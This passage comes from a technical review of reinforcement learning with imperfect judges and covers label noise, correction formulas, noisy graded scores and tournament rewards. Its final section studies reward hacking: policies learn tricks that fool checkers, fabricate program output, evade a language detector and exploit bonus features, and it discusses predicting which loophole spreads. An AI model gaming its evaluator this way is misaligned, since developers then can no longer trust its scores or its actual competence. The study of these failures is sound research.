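Their experiments don't confirm that noisy runs eventually catch up, because training stopped while the gaps were still open. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes them. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker compares answers with a key or runs tests.) The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, with artificial false positives and false negatives. It used the additional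 computation to draw more answers per prompt, but the accuracy gap persisted. Extra answers make the estimate of the weakened signal more precise but don't restore its size, so many more training steps might still have closed the gap.

A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because training settles where the pull towards the reference model balances the reward. Random errors weaken the reward, so El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy settles at a lower accuracy. In their idealised model, the final odds of a right answer satisfy

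final odds = reference odds × exp(J / (β × √(q(1 − q))))

with q calculated at the final accuracy. Suppose the reference model is right 30% of the time and β is 1. With false positives at 20% and false negatives at 10%, the policy settles at about 65% accuracy, while a perfect judge would take it close to 100%. But with β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula gives nearly 100% in both cases. At such prices a limited training budget is probably the more important reason why noisy runs end lower.

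### Reversing whole questions or single answers

Random errors looked most harmless in experiments that reversed the verdicts on whole questions. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. On a random share of the questions, they gave every right answer a reward of 0 and every wrong answer a reward of 1. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with no reversals. It still peaked at 72.02% with 40% of the questions reversed, which makes J 0.2. Training collapsed when 50% were reversed.

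Much of the rise from 5% may not have required correct verdicts, since rewarding the same model for stock phrases such as "We know that" raised its score to a peak of 70.21%. Training with correct verdicts raised the score 5.6 points higher than that, and training with 40% of the verdicts reversed raised it 1.8 points higher.

The tolerance also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at a J of 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, which limited its results even with perfect rewards. The theory describes only the average update, and a policy that is rarely right may produce too few informative groups for the errors to average out.

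Lv and colleagues expected reversals of single answers to do little more than slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that such reversals did more harm than reversals of whole groups. They trained two models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and reversed 10% of the verdicts in several ways. The table shows the best validation score, which is essentially the percentage of tests passed:

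| Verdicts reversed | Qwen3, 8B | GLM4, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| Whole groups of 16 answers | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| Single answers | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Single test results | 85.4 | 87.5 |

The results for single answers and single tests come from only one or two runs per model, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but there is a mathematical reason to expect the difference. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage and leaves the spread of the rewards unchanged. If this happens 10% of the time, the average advantage is 90% − 10% = 80% of its clean value, however hard the prompt is. Reversing single answers at the same rate also gives a J of 0.8, but it adds variance within the group. According to the formula above, 80% of the clean gap remains when half the answers are right, but only about 50% remains when 5% or 95% are right.

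Groups in which every answer is right add to the problem. With a perfect judge, these groups produce no update, and they still produce none if every verdict in the group is reversed. But if the judge errs on each answer independently 10% of the time, 81% of such groups contain at least one rejected answer. When exactly one of the 16 answers is rejected, its advantage is −3.9, so training strongly penalizes a correct program. These updates cancel on average, but they make training noisier. The effect probably mattered here, since the policies soon solved most of the problems.

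Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group reversals. Qwen's scores late in training stayed within one point of the clean runs at rates up to 20% and were two points lower at 30%. Its best scores were 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%. Because each setting had only a few runs and there were only 90 validation problems, the real loss at 20% could be almost three points. Even at 50%, the policy did better than before training, because a penalty for answers without a code block was still applied correctly.

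The set-up used by Plesner and colleagues also made it easier for training to tolerate errors, because it drew new errors each time a problem came up. Each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps, so the errors could average out even on a single problem. In the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors on individual answers lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping rule. In a short test, restoring the clipping rule raised the accuracy of the noisy run by about six points.

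The errors of real judges tend to be correlated, and they tend not to reverse the training signal completely. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a checker wrongly rejects all the correct answers in a group along with the incorrect ones, every answer gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that group but isn't misled either. Plesner and colleagues also simulated errors of this type. If a group has a 10% chance of having all its correct answers rejected and an independent 10% chance of having all its incorrect answers accepted, the correct signal survives 81% of the time, disappears 18% of the time, and changes sign 1% of the time, when both errors occur together.

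### When the answer key is wrong

An error in an answer key stays the same each time the question comes up in training, and it rewards one particular wrong answer. Suppose the policy is right on a question 40% of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scatters the rest. If the key contains the popular wrong answer, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones. J for this question is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, even if J is high across the dataset. If the key instead contains a number that the policy never writes, every answer earns 0, J is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the same point that a wrong label affects training only if the policy can produce answers that match it.

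This helps explain why random changes to an answer key can be fairly harmless. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered the numbers in a key for about 1,200 mathematics problems. Training still worked well with 60% of the labels wrong. With 90% wrong, it did worse than training on one correctly labelled problem, even though about 120 labels were still correct.

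*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports the losses of 1.5 to 9.8 points mentioned earlier, for labels drawn from a model's own mistakes. Such labels match what the policy already tends to write. When all the labels were wrong, the policy earned on average 149% more reward than with correct labels, while its answers became less varied. It was no more accurate than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and it did worse than the untrained model when both could make several attempts at a problem.

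Labels unrelated to the policy's answers were even worse when no correct labels remained. When the label for every problem was a random whole number, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's. The only signal then came from accidental matches, and a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9.

Zhu and Kang also discovered why an earlier study had found little harm from a dataset of supposedly wrong labels. They rechecked the labels with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and removed the 16.4% that were correct. Some of these were equivalent to the reference answer in a different form, and others were valid alternatives that the reference didn't list.

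But wrong labels that match the model's own errors don't always do much damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science. Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse when 50% of the labels were wrong. Llama fitted the wrong labels almost as quickly as the right ones, which suggests it was memorising answers.

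Part of the dispute is about wording, and the papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Lv and colleagues call a 3.8-point loss on MATH-500 strong robustness, while Zhu and Kang call noise destructive when making half the labels wrong lowers the score on the same test by just over three points. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, algorithms and errors differ.

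Natural labelling errors can also make trained models less accurate. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

### Correcting for known error rates

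If a developer knows the judge's error rates, a *backward correction* can undo the average effect of random errors on the reward:

corrected reward = (judged reward − F) / J

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers (F = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (N = 0.1), the corrected reward is about 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.29 for a rejected one. Right answers then earn an average reward of exactly 1, and wrong answers an average of 0.

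In ordinary GRPO this changes nothing, because the advantage formula cancels any constant shift or scaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation. They estimate how much of the variance comes from the judge's errors, subtract it, and divide by the square root of the remaining variance. If the estimate were exact, this would remove the 87% of the variance that is due to errors on the prompt with 5% right answers, and restore the gap to its full size. With the few answers in a real group, the estimate is rough and the remaining variance can come out negative, so they set a small positive minimum for it.

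They also test Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. There the backward correction does have an effect, as these accuracies show:

| Policy and task | False positives / false negatives | Perfect judge | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 10% / 20%, artificial | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 40% / 50%, artificial | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
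| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 30% / 40%, artificial | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 2% / 39%, reward model | – | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, code | 53% / 23%, reward model | – | 8.6% | 8.7% |

It's less clear that the gains come from correcting errors. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, so in Dr. GRPO the correction just multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Raising the learning rate and lowering the KL penalty's coefficient would have the same effect. In one case the corrected run even beat the run with a perfect judge, by 71.0% to 65.7%. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but training settings that didn't suit the perfect-judge run could also explain this result.

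Chance may account for some of the differences. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the backward correction alone, which according to their proof should train exactly like uncorrected GRPO. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower than uncorrected GRPO's with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with another. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over uncorrected GRPO with the same reward models.

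A judge's error rates are hard to measure. To estimate them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data and made wrong answers by altering numbers in correct solutions or inserting bugs into programs. A policy's own mistakes are likely to be more plausible than these, so the measured false positive rate may be too low.

A *forward correction* leaves the rewards as they are and changes the weight of each answer in the update. One version requires only the false negative rate, N, and gives accepted answers a weight of N and rejected answers a weight of N − 1. If N is 0.1, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. Right answers then have an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and wrong answers have an average weight of −J, so on average training acts only against wrong answers. Each weight equals the judged reward minus a constant. This constant has to replace the group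 average, because subtracting both would cancel the correction.

Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward correction converged faster and remained stable under heavier noise. This difference is probably because the backward formula divides by J. When J is 0.2, the corrected rewards for acceptance and rejection are 5 apart, so each remaining mistake causes a large update. Cai and colleagues also estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected.

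When the errors came from wrong labels, the forward correction did not consistently help. Zhu and Kang supplied it with the true noise rates for a dataset in which half the labels were wrong, and it did about as well as plain GRPO. On the database queries, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data, and for one large model it was clearly worse than no correction. The formulas assume that every question has the same error rates. Suppose that J is 1 on the half of the questions with correct labels and −0.5 on the other half. A correction based on the average, 0.25, treats both halves as having a weak but usable signal, so the policy keeps learning the wrong answers to the mislabelled questions.

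## What happens when the sampled answers are almost equally good?

The last section covered random errors in verdicts on answers that were clearly right or wrong. On open-ended tasks, judges usually give graded scores, and the answers to a prompt tend to become more alike as the policy improves. Eventually the real differences between them can become smaller than the noise in the judge's scores. GRPO rescales the scores in every group to the same spread, even when the differences between them are mostly noise.

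### Equal updates from unequal evidence

Suppose that a judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the answer's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Early in training, the true qualities of the answers to a prompt might have a standard deviation of 0.2, and later only 0.02. If s is this true spread and τ is the noise, then

correlation between score and quality = s / √(s² + τ²)

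and the two groups compare as follows:

| | Early group, s = 0.2 | Late group, s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and quality | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Share of the score variance due to quality | 80% | 4% |
| Chance of pushing a better answer the right way | 98% | 58% |
| Spread of the scores | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Spread of the advantages in GRPO | 1 | 1 |

The late group changes the policy about as much as the early one, although 96% of the variance in its advantages is noise.

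The chances in the third row come from a formula in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). An answer one true standard deviation above the group's average has a Φ(s/τ) chance of getting a positive advantage, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula leaves out the noise in the group's average, but including it would change the figures by less than a percentage point in a group of eight. Most answers are closer to the average than this one, so their advantages are more likely to have the wrong sign. If the qualities are also normally distributed, the chance of the right sign across all answers is 85% in the early group and 56% in the late one.

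Random noise averages out over many groups, so the late group still moves the policy in the right direction on average, but less than a quarter as strongly as the early group. Consistent bias in the judge remains, so if the judge adds 0.02 to the score of a longer answer, that bonus equals a tenth of a standard deviation of quality in the early group and a full standard deviation in the late group.

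Rescaling also changes how much real differences matter. Suppose that, under the earlier rubric with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, half the answers in a group miss only the optional criterion and the rest meet every criterion. The rewards are 0.90 and 1.0, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the first half instead met every criterion except the one against dangerous advice, the rewards would be 0.69 and 1.0, but the advantages would still be −1 and +1. The designer's weights affect the advantages only when answers in the same group differ on several criteria.

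### How noisy are real scores?

A noise level of a tenth of the scale is realistic for some tasks. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing only the wording, order or format. Three recent language models scored the plans from 1 to 10. For plans of medium or high quality, the scores for versions of the same plan had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points with two travellers and 1.0 with eight. A language model wrote some of the versions, so a few may have differed slightly in content, but even mechanical changes had large effects. Changing the order in which a plan for three people discussed the travellers raised one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

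That judge, Gemini 3 Flash, always gave identical scores to identical inputs, so repeating calls would have shown no noise and averaging them would not have helped. More structured judging helped only sometimes. For plans with eight travellers, the variance of Gemini's scores was 1.57 with a single overall mark, 0.82 with a fixed-weight rubric and 2.22 with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. With two travellers, the single overall mark varied least.

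In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how this noise can stall training. They study agents that use search tools to plan trips or write research reports. As such a policy improves, the judge's scores for answers to the same prompt fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. For one example prompt, they scored each answer several times, and the scores for a single answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers. They argue that GRPO then amplifies random variation and preferences for length until these dominate the updates.

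### When the judge gives every answer the same score

A judge with coarse scores can fail in the opposite way, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which all the answers tie. GPT-5's many ties in Landesberg's experiment suggest that this can happen often. Training can also make ties more common. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament-GRPO* that a policy may soon learn to meet a rubric's easy or stylistic criteria. All its answers then earn full marks on those criteria, even if they still differ in their use of evidence or depth of insight.

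A tied group can still change the policy, because any KL penalty or bonus for varied output applies regardless of how good the answers are. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured the two parts of the update separately. The part due to rewards shrank as the variance of the rewards fell, while the part due to the penalty and the bonus was about the same size for every prompt. They argue that when many prompts give little reward signal, the penalty and the bonus push the policy towards stock reasoning that hardly depends on the question.

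A judge that is almost saturated may do more harm than one that always ties. If a judge gives nearly every answer an 8 but has a 5% chance of giving a 9 for no good reason, 66% of groups of eight are tied and have no effect. Another 28% contain exactly one 9, and that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of this size. Finer scores, such as the probability-weighted marks described earlier, would remove the ties, but they help only if the decimals carry information about quality, because GRPO would enlarge a difference between 8.01 and 8.02 as much as one between 8 and 9.

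In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write reasoning that a second, fixed model then turned into a program. If every program in a group passes its tests, a pass-or-fail reward can't separate the answers, so they added a reward model's score for the quality of the reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, average success on four coding benchmarks was 52.3% with the pass-or-fail reward alone and 51.6% with the added score. It rose to 54.9% when they multiplied the added score by the *uplift*, which is how much more often the second model succeeded with the reasoning than without it. If the second model always solves a problem unaided, reasoning can't produce any uplift, so a group in which every program passes stays tied.

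### Leaving out the division

The most direct remedy for amplified noise is to subtract the group's average and skip the division by the standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested this on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. It wrote eight answers to each of 10,000 chat prompts, and a reward model scored them. Two of the three rewards multiplied this score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the others in its group, either in wording or in meaning. In the table, the first number in each cell is the result with the division and the second is the result without it:

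| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.1 → 2.3 |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.8 → 3.6 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.4 → 5.5 |

Leaving out the division improved eight of the nine results, and the one decline was well within the margin of error. GPT-4o judged which answers won, so the gains don't just reflect the reward model's scoring. With pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics, the division made little difference. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation, because checking answers against a key produces little noise. But they didn't measure the reward model's noise, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

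The last column also suggests that rewarding differences in meaning can keep answers from becoming so similar. The untrained model gave 5.3 distinct answers per prompt, and ordinary GRPO reduced this to 2.1. Adding this reward and dropping the division preserved the variety and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 6.4 points over ordinary GRPO. Dropping the division alone raised it by 3.8 points.

Leaving out the division stops the amplification but doesn't remove the noise. In the example at the start of the section, the scores have a spread of 0.22 in the early group and 0.10 in the late group, so the early group's update becomes 2.2 times as large. If a batch contains equal numbers of both kinds of group, the share of variance due to quality rises from 42% with the division to 67% without it. A developer who knew the true spread and the noise could do much better by replacing each score with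 the best estimate of the answer's quality. That estimate keeps 80% of the score's distance from the average in the early group and only 4% in the late one, which would make the early group's update about 46 times as large.

El Mansouri and colleagues' correction for random verdicts would have the opposite effect here. It subtracts the noise from the variance before dividing, so the late group's scores would be divided by 0.02 instead of 0.10. This would restore the average signal to full strength but make the noise five times as large.

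There are also reasons to keep the division, which acts as a step size that adapts to each prompt. When verdicts are reliable, rewards with a small spread can still be informative. If a policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.5 for a problem it solves half of the time. Without the division, the hard problem produces smaller updates, even though its rare successes may be the most useful examples in the batch. The division also removes the effect of the judge's scale, so a judge that uses only the marks from 7 to 9 has as much influence on training as one that uses the whole range.

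Results with Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division, give some reason for caution about removing it. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, Wang and colleagues report a peak success rate of 70.9% for GRPO and 23.2% for Dr. GRPO, though the two did about equally well on three other tasks. Yang and colleagues compared them on research reports judged by a language model, using two scoring methods and two checkpoints, and GRPO did better in three of the four comparisons. Dr. GRPO also changes how the update accounts for answer length, so the division may not explain all of these differences.

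Batch-level rescaling is a compromise that subtracts each group's own average but divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. This removes the effect of the judge's scale while leaving smaller updates for groups with tightly clustered scores. In the example, the share of variance due to quality is 67%, the same as without any division. But hard problems with reliable verdicts still lose influence, because dividing every group by the same number treats a small spread the same way whether it comes from similar answers or from rare successes.

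### Skipping groups with little variation

Developers can also leave out prompts whose answers all get similar rewards. Wang and colleagues justify this with an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update relative to the typical error in estimating it from G answers. For advantages without the division, they prove that

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √G × √(variance of the rewards) / σ

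where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the rewards. The variance in this formula includes the noise, so the limit never falls below √G, even if the answers are equally good and the rewards contain no signal at all. But random noise doesn't contribute to the average update, so the same proof also works with the variance of the true qualities alone. The limit then becomes √G × s/τ in the earlier notation. For groups of eight, it is 5.7 in the early group and 0.57 in the late one. Raising the late group's limit to 5.7 would take a hundred times as many answers.

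The method in *RAGEN-2* ranks the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and trains only on the top ones, taking just enough to account for 90% of the total variance. The rewards came from games, answer keys and similar environments rather than from a judge. With GRPO and a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the peak success rate on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 12.1% to 21.1%. It rose by one or two points on two mathematical tasks and fell by three on FrozenLake. With PPO, it rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. On Sokoban, skipping the other prompts also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%.

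Filtering works best when the variance differs greatly between prompts. In one FrozenLake run with GRPO, all the prompts had similar variances, so the filter discarded useful data and success fell by five points. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the first batch by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. This ratio was 0.33 in the failed run and above 1.1 in two successful ones.

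The filter can also select prompts whose scores vary because of noise rather than differences in answer quality. In Wang and colleagues' FrozenLake experiments, the filter's advantage disappeared once at least 80% of the moves were random. A judge whose noise varies between prompts could cause the same problem. In Zheng and colleagues' data, rewording produced nearly twice as much variance in the scores of plans for eight travellers as in those for two. A filter based on variance would therefore tend to favour prompts with more travellers even if their plans didn't differ more in quality.

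DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards only groups whose rewards are all equal. This is safer because it loses no information from the judge. But it doesn't help with a judge that scores to several decimal places, since exact ties hardly ever occur.

### Ranking the answers in a tournament

The remaining approach is to get better information from the judge. Many judges are better at comparing two answers than at scoring them separately, so *ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* replace scores with the results of a tournament among the answers to each prompt.

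In *ArenaRL*, the policy first writes one answer by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares every other sampled answer with this one, and the results determine the starting positions in a knockout bracket. The strongest answer is paired with the weakest, so that good answers don't eliminate each other early. Answers that are eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores. The judge compares each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

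With eight answers, the seeded knockout takes 14 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on travel planning and measured how often two other judges preferred its plans to those of a strong commercial model. The win rate was 16.4% before reinforcement learning, 32.5% after training with the seeded knockout and 32.9% after training with every pair. A knockout with random starting positions that eliminated answers after two losses also took about 14 comparisons but reached 30.2%. Comparing each of the other answers only with the first took seven comparisons and reached 27.8%.

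In the main experiment, ordinary GRPO with separate scores left the win rate on travel planning at 16.4%, while *ArenaRL* raised it to 41.8%. On research reports the win rates were 25.2% and 64.3%, but the first figure covers only the 17% of tasks on which the GRPO policy produced a valid report. *ArenaRL*'s judge read the policy's reasoning and tool use, whereas the judge for ordinary GRPO read only the final answer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tournament.

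*Tournament-GRPO* provides a fairer test, because the same judge scored or compared the same kind of material for every method. A Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters wrote eight research reports per prompt, and a model with 72 billion parameters judged them. The answers played one or more random knockouts, earning a point for each win, and the totals became rewards. After the first pass through the data, the results were:

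| Source of the reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | at least 8 | 11 hours | 39.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 |
| One knockout | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 |

A single knockout took five times as long as separate scoring, even though it needed no more calls. This is probably because the judge has to read two long reports in each call, and each round can't start until the previous one finishes.

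The scores don't rise steadily with the number of knockouts, although more knockouts should make the ranking more accurate. After the second pass, the run with three knockouts had fallen to 47.8, while the run with four had risen to 55.0. GDPO, one of the methods with separate scores, had also reached 50.7, slightly more than the run that compared all pairs. GDPO normalises the score for each criterion separately before combining them. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of several points between settings may be chance.

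The advantage over separate scores in general seems more secure. When another Qwen model judged policies from the end of the first pass, the tournament versions scored between 38.6 and 43.1, the version that compared all pairs scored 35.5, and the best version with separate scores scored 33.5. The gap was much smaller on medical questions from HealthBench Professional, where the best tournament version scored 52.5, the best version with separate scores 50.6, and the untrained model 47.3.

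Tournaments still produce updates of the same size whether the evidence for the ranking is strong or weak. *ArenaRL* turns the ranking into evenly spaced rewards and rescales them, so the best of eight answers always gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst gets −1.53, even if all eight are equally good and the order is random. A judge that scores answers separately can at least give two of them the same score, while *Tournament-GRPO* requires the judge to choose a winner every time. Tournaments can therefore help only when the judge's comparisons are more reliable than its scores, and Yu found that comparisons were close to chance for outcomes of nearly equal value.

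Relative rewards also make training harder to monitor. An answer earns points only by beating others from the same policy, so the average reward stays the same whether the answers all improve or all get worse. Yang and colleagues therefore used the reward curve only to check that the calculation was working and relied on a separate benchmark to see whether the policy was improving.

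## When does a model learn to exploit its judge's errors?

Random errors in a judge's scores largely average out, but errors tied to a recognisable feature of an answer consistently push the policy in the same direction. If the judge wrongly accepts answers with that feature, training makes the feature more common, so the judge errs more often. False positives that were rare at first can eventually account for nearly all of the reward.

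In an invented example, honest attempts at a hard prompt succeed 20% of the time, and the judge marks all of them correctly. But 1% of the policy's answers use a trick that always fools the judge and never solves the problem. The policy can't simply choose to be right. It can only attempt the problem and succeed one time in five, whereas the trick pays every time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the trick relative to an honest attempt, the results are:

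| Round | Answers using the trick | Answers accepted | Answers correct | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 56% | 65% | 9% | 62% |
| 14 | 99% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 99.5% |

The judge's J on the policy's answers falls from 0.99 to almost zero, even though the judge never changes. A judge that accepted 20% of wrong answers at random would make far more mistakes at the start, but its J would stay at 0.8 and the policy would keep improving.

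For a trick to spread like this, the policy has to produce it sometimes, and the trick has to pay better than the policy's other answers. In a large GRPO group, its average advantage is

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where a is the share of the trick's uses that the judge accepts and q is the share of all answers that it accepts. A trick that works 60% of the time has an advantage of +1.0 on a prompt where q is 0.2, and −0.22 on one where q is 0.7. On the easier prompt, training discourages the trick even though the judge usually falls for it.

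### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker and used it to train two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Before training, the Qwen model got 20.6% right and the OLMo model 16.2%. The table shows their accuracy on new questions after 500 steps.

| Planted error | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
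|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain word related to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

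Random errors mainly delayed training, although the OLMo model had not caught up by the end. The policies also coped with false negatives tied to a format by learning to avoid that format. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to fool the language detector.

Accepting near misses stopped progress early. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed, which left the policy little to learn from.

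The last two rows differ only in the word that triggers the error, but one led to a plateau and the other to collapse. After the polite opening, the policies solved the problem mostly as before, but with the programming word, they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers with the feature would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if the feature tends to accompany right answers. They then trained the OLMo model 51 more times, each time with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

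| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A phrase that accompanied wrong answers caused collapse if it was common at the start and usually disappeared if it was rare. A phrase that accompanied right answers spread with them even if it was rare at the start, and training then plateaued. The policy thus learns features of good answers more easily, but exploiting them does less damage.

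A low initial error rate offered little protection. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it ended up worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward taught these policies to overestimate or underestimate.

Errors that the checker made only some of the time did much less harm. When the programming word fooled the checker only half of the time, the policies didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. The advantage formula suggests that this is because honest answers, once they are right more than half of the time, earn more reward on average than a trick that works half of the time.

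### Which error does the policy find first?

Real judges have many flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer could predict which one a policy would exploit. They used 14 kinds of empty or meaningless reply that judges sometimes accept as correct solutions to mathematics problems. For each kind, they multiplied its share of the starting policy's answers by the rate at which the judge accepted it, and then by the 256 answers in each training step. The result, which they call *exposure*, is the expected number of rewarded replies of that kind per step. A reply that makes up 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, while one that makes up only 0.3% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

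Before fine-tuning, the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave such replies in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to produce each kind in roughly 0.3% to 4% of its answers, and then ran GRPO against seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first kind of reply to take off was the one with the highest exposure. The judge accepted that kind most often in only 6 of these runs, and the policy produced it most often in only 2. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 took off within the 300 steps.

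All 12 runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Exploitation never occurred on easy problems, where a successful trick had a much smaller advantage because most answers in its group also passed. In a follow-up run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the reply that had spread. The reply with the next-highest exposure did not replace it, and a third reply spread instead. The judge had accepted the reply with the next-highest exposure 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's answers overall.

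*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) proposes a simpler risk score, which multiplies the judge's false positive rate by the share of questions the policy gets wrong. The result is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. The score can rank training set-ups by risk, but it doesn't distinguish one common flaw from many rare ones.

Chance also affects whether a model learns to exploit its judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Newer judges may be less likely to accept empty or trivial replies. Lyu and colleagues tested two recent Qwen judges on 14 trivial replies. The older judge accepted one of them on 85% of problems, while the newer accepted none of them on more than 1.5%.

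More subtle biases can take much longer to show. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a 27-billion-parameter model score answers against a rubric and then added a bonus for a chosen feature. Because they recorded the score without the bonus, they could see when the two came apart. They trained a Qwen3 policy with four billion parameters on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks, with four different features. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs:

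| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

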